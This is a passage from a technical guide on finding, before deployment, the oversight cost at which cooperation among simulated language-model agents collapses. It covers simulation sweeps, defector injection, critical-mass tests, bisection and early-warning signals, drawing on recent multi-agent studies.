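Only the first experiment varied the price of a single kind of sanction, and it tested just two prices. Nishimoto and colleagues tested five communication delays, a finer sweep than in any of these experiments. A suitable test would also need agents that respond to enforcement. If fines don't change behaviour, as with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the feedback that produces a fold is missing. Teo's results suggest that copies of one model would tend to stop cooperating at about the same time, since the relative spread of choices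 was 0.11 among agents with identical settings and 0.20 among people.

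## How to locate a threshold before deployment

Almost no published experiment with language models has varied the cost of oversight, so anyone deploying such agents has to find the critical cost for their own system. The six steps below rely mainly on simulation. They begin with a rough calculation to narrow the range of costs to test, because simulated runs can be expensive.

### Step 1: List who pays, and estimate the critical cost

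The list should cover every burden of oversight, including waiting time that nobody bills for. For each, the designer needs to know whether only cooperators bear it, whether it applies even when nobody misbehaves, whether it grows when other agents leave, and whether an agent can avoid it while still cooperating. These details determine which model fits.

For networks, physicists often use a pair approximation, which replaces thousands of agents with two numbers: the share of agents that cooperate and the share of links that join two cooperators. The second number reflects clustering. If half the agents cooperate and are placed at random, a quarter of the links join two cooperators, and clustering raises that share. For each possible neighbourhood, the equations give an agent's payoff, the probability that it copies a neighbour, and the resulting change in both numbers.

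*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* tests this method against the simulations of link fees on a scale-free network described earlier. When a defector earns 1.1 from a cooperator, the equations predict full cooperation at a fee of 0.5901 and almost total defection at 0.5902. The simulated threshold is 0.58. The prediction is less than 2% too high, but a fee of 0.585 would look safe despite being above the simulated threshold.

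The approximation gets worse as the temptation to defect or the link fee rises. It is also wrong after the drop, where the equations predict almost total defection but cooperators and defectors coexist in the simulations. Part of the error probably arises because the equations use an average payoff for neighbours, and a hub's payoff can be far from that average.

Payoff calculations are less useful for language models, which often respond to incentives in unexpected ways. A designer can measure their responses instead. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents a list of which of two opinions every other agent supported, then asked which one they wanted to support. Let u be the first opinion's lead, from −1 when nobody supports it to 1 when everybody does. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs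 of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(u + h))]

Here β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference. In theory, a population can stay on the side it does not prefer only if β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

This is the logit rule in different symbols. In the minimal model, β equals (b + k)/4T, so β is above 1 exactly when the feedback, b + k, exceeds four times the noise, T. At T = 0.1, β is 3, and the formula gives a fold at a monitoring cost of 0.26, the same as before.

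De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting populations with 95% of agents on the side they did not prefer. The formula correctly separated the populations that stayed there from those that moved back. These agents had no payoffs, and nobody monitored them. To apply the method to oversight, a designer could tell one agent the cost of an oversight check and the share of other agents that cooperate, vary both, and record what the agent does.

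*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which measurable features of a human population predicted its tipping point. It warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable, so such an estimate needs further testing.

### Step 2: Raise the cost, then lower it

The sweep described earlier for groups of people can also be run with simulated agents. Starting with agents that cooperate, the cost rises in small steps and then falls again. The agents keep their state, including their memories, from one step to the next. On the way down, the cost may have to fall below zero, becoming a subsidy, as it would in the minimal model with T = 0.1.

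De Marzo and colleagues ran such a sweep with 50 ordinary agents and up to 30 stubborn ones that never changed their opinion. They varied the number of stubborn agents and the side those agents supported, rather than a cost. The population switched sides abruptly, and the switch happened at a different point in each direction. Across models and opinions, the switching points clustered around the values predicted from single agents.

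Slow adjustment may explain part of the gap. The researchers allowed 50 updates at each new setting before measuring. If each update involved one agent, as in their main simulations, each agent had only one chance to respond on average. A separate test gives stronger evidence of bistability. On one contested political question, 35 stubborn agents moved the population to the other side, and it stayed there after they left. On energy policy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

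### Step 3: Look for two peaks

Averages can hide a jump, so the designer should plot how many runs with identical agents and costs end at each level of cooperation. On the scale-free network, this plot has two peaks when the fee is within the critical range and one peak when it is above or below that range.

Cooperation may return without help if runs switch back and forth between the peaks, but recovery will need intervention if each run stays at the peak it reached first.

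The runs need different starting points, or they may miss one of the outcomes. In one case studied by De Marzo and colleagues, evenly divided populations always moved to the same side, so a test that used only balanced starts would have found a single outcome. When 70–80% of the agents started on the other side, some runs went each way, and at 90% almost all runs stayed there.

### Step 4: Repeat at several population sizes

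A larger population may have a sharper or different threshold, or another outcome altogether. On the scale-free network, the critical fee stabilizes as the population grows.

Language-model populations are less regular. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. In small populations, the number varied substantially between runs. As populations grew, the required share rose in some cases and fell in others before settling. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that simulations above a critical group size match deterministic equations, which can then be used to find the basins of attraction.

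Those equations may be of little use for a team of twenty, so the tests should include the size the designer intends to deploy and any size the system might grow to.

### Step 5: Inject defectors

Because cooperation can look healthy until it collapses, the designer has to disturb it to find out how much it can withstand. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) did this with simulated networks of 100 agents. At each step, a newcomer copied the strategy of an existing agent, usually a successful one, and a random agent left. The newcomer had a 60% chance of linking to the agent it copied and a probability q of linking to each of that agent's neighbours.

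The researchers put one cheater into a network of cooperators and waited until one strategy had disappeared. They repeated this 20,000 times at each value of q. Cooperation nearly always survived over a wide range of q values, then the survival rate dropped steeply. In the reverse test, a lone cooperator failed to take over a network of cheaters in at least some runs at every value of q. These results concern the density of links, but the same test works for the cost of oversight.

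Testing with a single defector shows only whether cooperation can survive the smallest disturbance. To measure cooperation's basin of attraction, the designer can make 5%, 10%, 20% and more of the agents defect for a while, then let them choose freely again. In the minimal model, this test would reveal a shrinking margin that the cooperation rate does not show.

Some agents may keep defecting whatever happens, and the share of them needed to overturn an established behaviour is called the critical mass. Researchers have measured it in language-model populations with the naming game, in which random pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same word. Flint and colleagues fill every ordinary agent's memory with one word and add committed agents that always use another. They start with 50% committed agents and keep halving the search range until they find the critical mass to within about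 one percentage point.

The position of committed agents in the network can matter more than their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents based on four older models. They ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents to find the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

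| Position of committed agents | Median critical mass, network with large hubs | Median critical mass, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, a test that places committed agents at random would overstate the critical mass sixfold if the hubs were the ones to fail. The designer also needs control runs with no committed agents, because the convention collapsed without them in 15 of the cases that Passaro and colleagues tested.

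The critical mass needed to change a convention can differ greatly depending on the direction of the change. In one DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could shift the shared word from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. How well a system resists collapse is therefore a poor guide to how much effort recovery would take.

Flint and colleagues also found that passing through a third word sometimes made a change easier, or possible at all. Fewer than 10% of these detours required fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. Second-order free riders can create a similar detour in oversight systems by displacing punishers, which leaves cooperation vulnerable to defectors. The tests should therefore also inject second-order free riders, first alone and then followed by defectors.

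Only the method carries over from these experiments. The percentages don't indicate what an oversight system can withstand, because in the naming game all words are equally rewarding, no agent gains by refusing to coordinate, and none spends resources on monitoring.

### Step 6: Narrow the interval and check the operating cost

Bisection tests the midpoint of an interval of oversight costs and keeps the half that contains the threshold. The designer might do 30 runs at each midpoint and count the cost as too high if cooperation collapses in at least half of them. Seven halvings reduce an interval of width 1 to 0.008 and take 210 runs, compared with about 3,000 for testing every hundredth. A second search, starting from low cooperation, finds the cost at which cooperation returns.

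Bisection can go wrong if cooperation fails, recovers and fails again as the cost rises. The sweep in step 2 should reveal this. Chance can also send the search into the wrong half. If the true collapse rate at a midpoint is 40%, there is still about an 18% chance that at least 15 of 30 runs will collapse, so both ends of the final interval are worth rerunning.

An oversight cost at which half the runs collapse is far too high for deployment. The designer should choose a lower cost and test it with many more runs. If none of n independent runs collapses, the highest collapse rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

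| Runs without a collapse | Upper limit on the collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies to a period as long as the simulated run. If each run represents one day, a 1% collapse rate would mean a 63% chance of at least one collapse in 100 days.

Hundreds of runs take a lot of compute if every decision requires a call to a language model. Flint and colleagues instead get the model's choice probabilities once for each possible memory, then sample from the stored values. With two words and a memory of up to three interactions, there are only 85 possible memories. This would be harder for agents with long written histories.

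### What early-warning signals measure

Once the system is running, the operator can watch for signs that it is becoming less stable. Near a fold, a population recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the forces that return it to its usual state weaken. The effects of one disturbance then overlap with those of the next, so fluctuations become larger and successive measurements become more alike (rising autocorrelation).

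The table shows the size of these effects in the minimal model with 1,000 agents and T equal to 0.1. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, about once per period. Recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its original size.

| Monitoring cost | Cooperation | Recovery time, periods | Autocorrelation between periods | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
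| 0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.2 points |
| 0.2 | 97.6% | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 points |
| 0.25 | 94.4% | 2.7 | 0.69 | 1.2 points |

At a cost of 0.26, just short of the fold, recovery takes about ten periods.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews such signals for climate tipping points. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line, so extending the line to zero gives an estimate of the critical point. This method works best when the system is already close to collapse. In the minimal model, extrapolating from measurements at costs of 0.2 and 0.25 gives a collapse at 0.27, close to the true value of 0.26, while extrapolating from measurements at 0 and 0.1 gives 0.88.

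Cavaliere and colleagues tested warning signals on their simulated networks. As the risk of collapse rose, cooperators took longer to eliminate a cheater, and cheaters became more numerous before they disappeared. The balance between cooperative and exploitative links also changed. All the signals were accurate close to the collapse, and most were moderately accurate further from it.

Those results probably overstate how reliable the signals are. The researchers set the recovery rate to zero in runs where cooperation collapsed, so part of the rate's decline near the threshold reflects collapses that had already happened. They also had 20,000 runs at each setting, while an operator sees only one history.

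*Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2025) trained five types of neural network to predict whether 100 agents would recover after 10% of them began to defect. Their inputs were the changing numbers of cooperators, defectors and links between them. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread, accuracy was only about 60% after 30 to 100 steps, compared with 50% for guessing when both outcomes are equally common. Accuracy improved after 500 or 1,000 steps, but by then the outcome may already have been partly visible.

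When payoffs had a weak effect, overall accuracy was high, but the detectors identified collapses poorly because there were so few. If only 2% of populations collapse, a detector that never gives a warning is 98% accurate. The operator needs to know what share of collapses the detector catches and what share of its alarms are correct.

### False alarms and missed collapses

A sensitive alarm can produce more false warnings than useful ones. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports more than 50% false positives with an alarm threshold of one standard deviation. At two standard deviations, false positives fell to about 10%, and the alarm detected up to 65% of collapses. If an alarm with the same rates as the two-standard-deviation one monitored 1,000 agent systems, 50 of which were heading for collapse, it would detect up to about 32 of those and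 raise about 95 false alarms.

Watching several signals reduces the chance of missing a collapse, but *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts* points out that it also increases false alarms. With four independent signals that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. Combining the signals into a single measure may work better. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals even though they have no critical transition.

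Other collapses give no warning. A single large shock, such as a faulty update that makes a third of the agents defect at once, can push a population out of its basin while its recovery rate is still normal. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* finds no reason to expect an early signal in this case, and no consistent signal when constant strong noise causes the switch. Only the injection tests in step 5 can show whether the population would survive such a shock.

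Raising costs too fast can also make the warning signs unreliable. Slowing recovery is informative when conditions change gradually and the population stays close to equilibrium. If a fee doubles overnight, the operator has no trend to measure, and cooperation may collapse at a cost that agents could have adapted to if it had risen more slowly.

Neural networks can detect some of these collapses, but Du Plessis and colleagues report that they remain prone to false alarms in cases unlike their training data. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a model learns how a system behaves at known settings and predicts transitions at untested ones. Tests of any such method must include systems that did not collapse, so that they can measure how often it gives false alarms.

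### From simulation to deployment

A threshold measured on one set of agents may not hold for another. On the same political question, De Marzo and colleagues found two lasting outcomes for Gemma 3 27B but only one for Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that more capable models tend to follow the majority more closely, so upgrading the model could make a system bistable when it wasn't before.

Thresholds measured in people are a poor substitute for testing the agents themselves. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* estimated the critical mass for seven of twelve models, and none fell within the human range of 21–25%. The critical mass was 20% for two models and 30% or more for the other five.

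Mixing models can also move the threshold. In the minimal model with T = 0.1, replacing one in five agents with a noisier one (T = 0.4) lowers the critical cost from 0.26 to just under 0.20, and replacing half lowers it to 0.10. A system running safely at a cost of 0.2 could therefore collapse after a fifth of its agents are replaced. If agents meet at random, the designer can estimate this effect by measuring each model's response curve and averaging the curves, weighted by each model's share of the agents.

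The threshold also depends on which agents interact. For Phi-4, Passaro and colleagues found that the median critical mass for overturning the less preferred word was 26% when all agents could meet, but 10% when each had only four partners. For Llama, overturning the preferred word took 24% when all agents could meet and 31% with four partners each. A test in which all agents can meet may therefore overstate or understate robustness.

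For agents that keep learning, the simulation must copy the whole training schedule, not only its final settings, because temporary exploration can permanently change the outcome, as it did in the games Leonardos and Piliouras studied. Developers should repeat the response measurements and the runs at the operating cost after any change to the models, learning settings, population mix or network.

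### Raising the cost in stages

The safety margin should reflect the largest disturbance the designer expects, because a fixed percentage below the critical cost may be too little. If a bad update made 15% of agents defect, cooperation in the minimal model with T = 0.1 would survive at a monitoring cost of 0.2 but not at 0.25, although both are below the critical cost. The margin also has to allow for errors in the estimate and for differences between the simulation and the real system.

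An operator can begin a rollout with one isolated group and a small, reversible fee increase. At each stage, the operator introduces a small, controlled disturbance and times the recovery before raising the fee again. If recovery slows, the operator should wait longer between stages. In the minimal model, about 2% of a small disturbance remains after ten periods at a cost of 0.25, but about 36% remains at 0.26.

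Acting quickly may save cooperation even after the cost has passed the critical level. In the earlier example of members sharing a bill, raising the bill to 0.26 made participation decline slowly. Cutting it to 0.24 in the tenth month, when participation was 43%, would bring participation back to 60%. A month later, participation would have fallen just below 40%, and the same cut would fail. If approving the cut took two months and making it took another, the process would have to begin by month seven, when half the members were still taking part. Du Plessis and colleagues likewise argue that the value of a warning depends on whether it leaves enough time to decide and act.

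Returning to the old fee may not revive cooperation after a full collapse, so the designer should test a recovery plan before deployment by forcing simulated populations to collapse, applying the plan and counting how many recover. The plan might include a temporary subsidy, and the money for it has to be available in advance. The downward sweep in step 2 helps to estimate how large the subsidy needs to be.

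An operator can also restore software agents' saved memories and settings from before the collapse, which is not possible with people. Restoring too few agents at once could fail. In the noiseless minimal model at a monitoring cost of 0.3, the dividing line is 75%, so restoring half the agents would return them to a population where defecting has the higher payoff.
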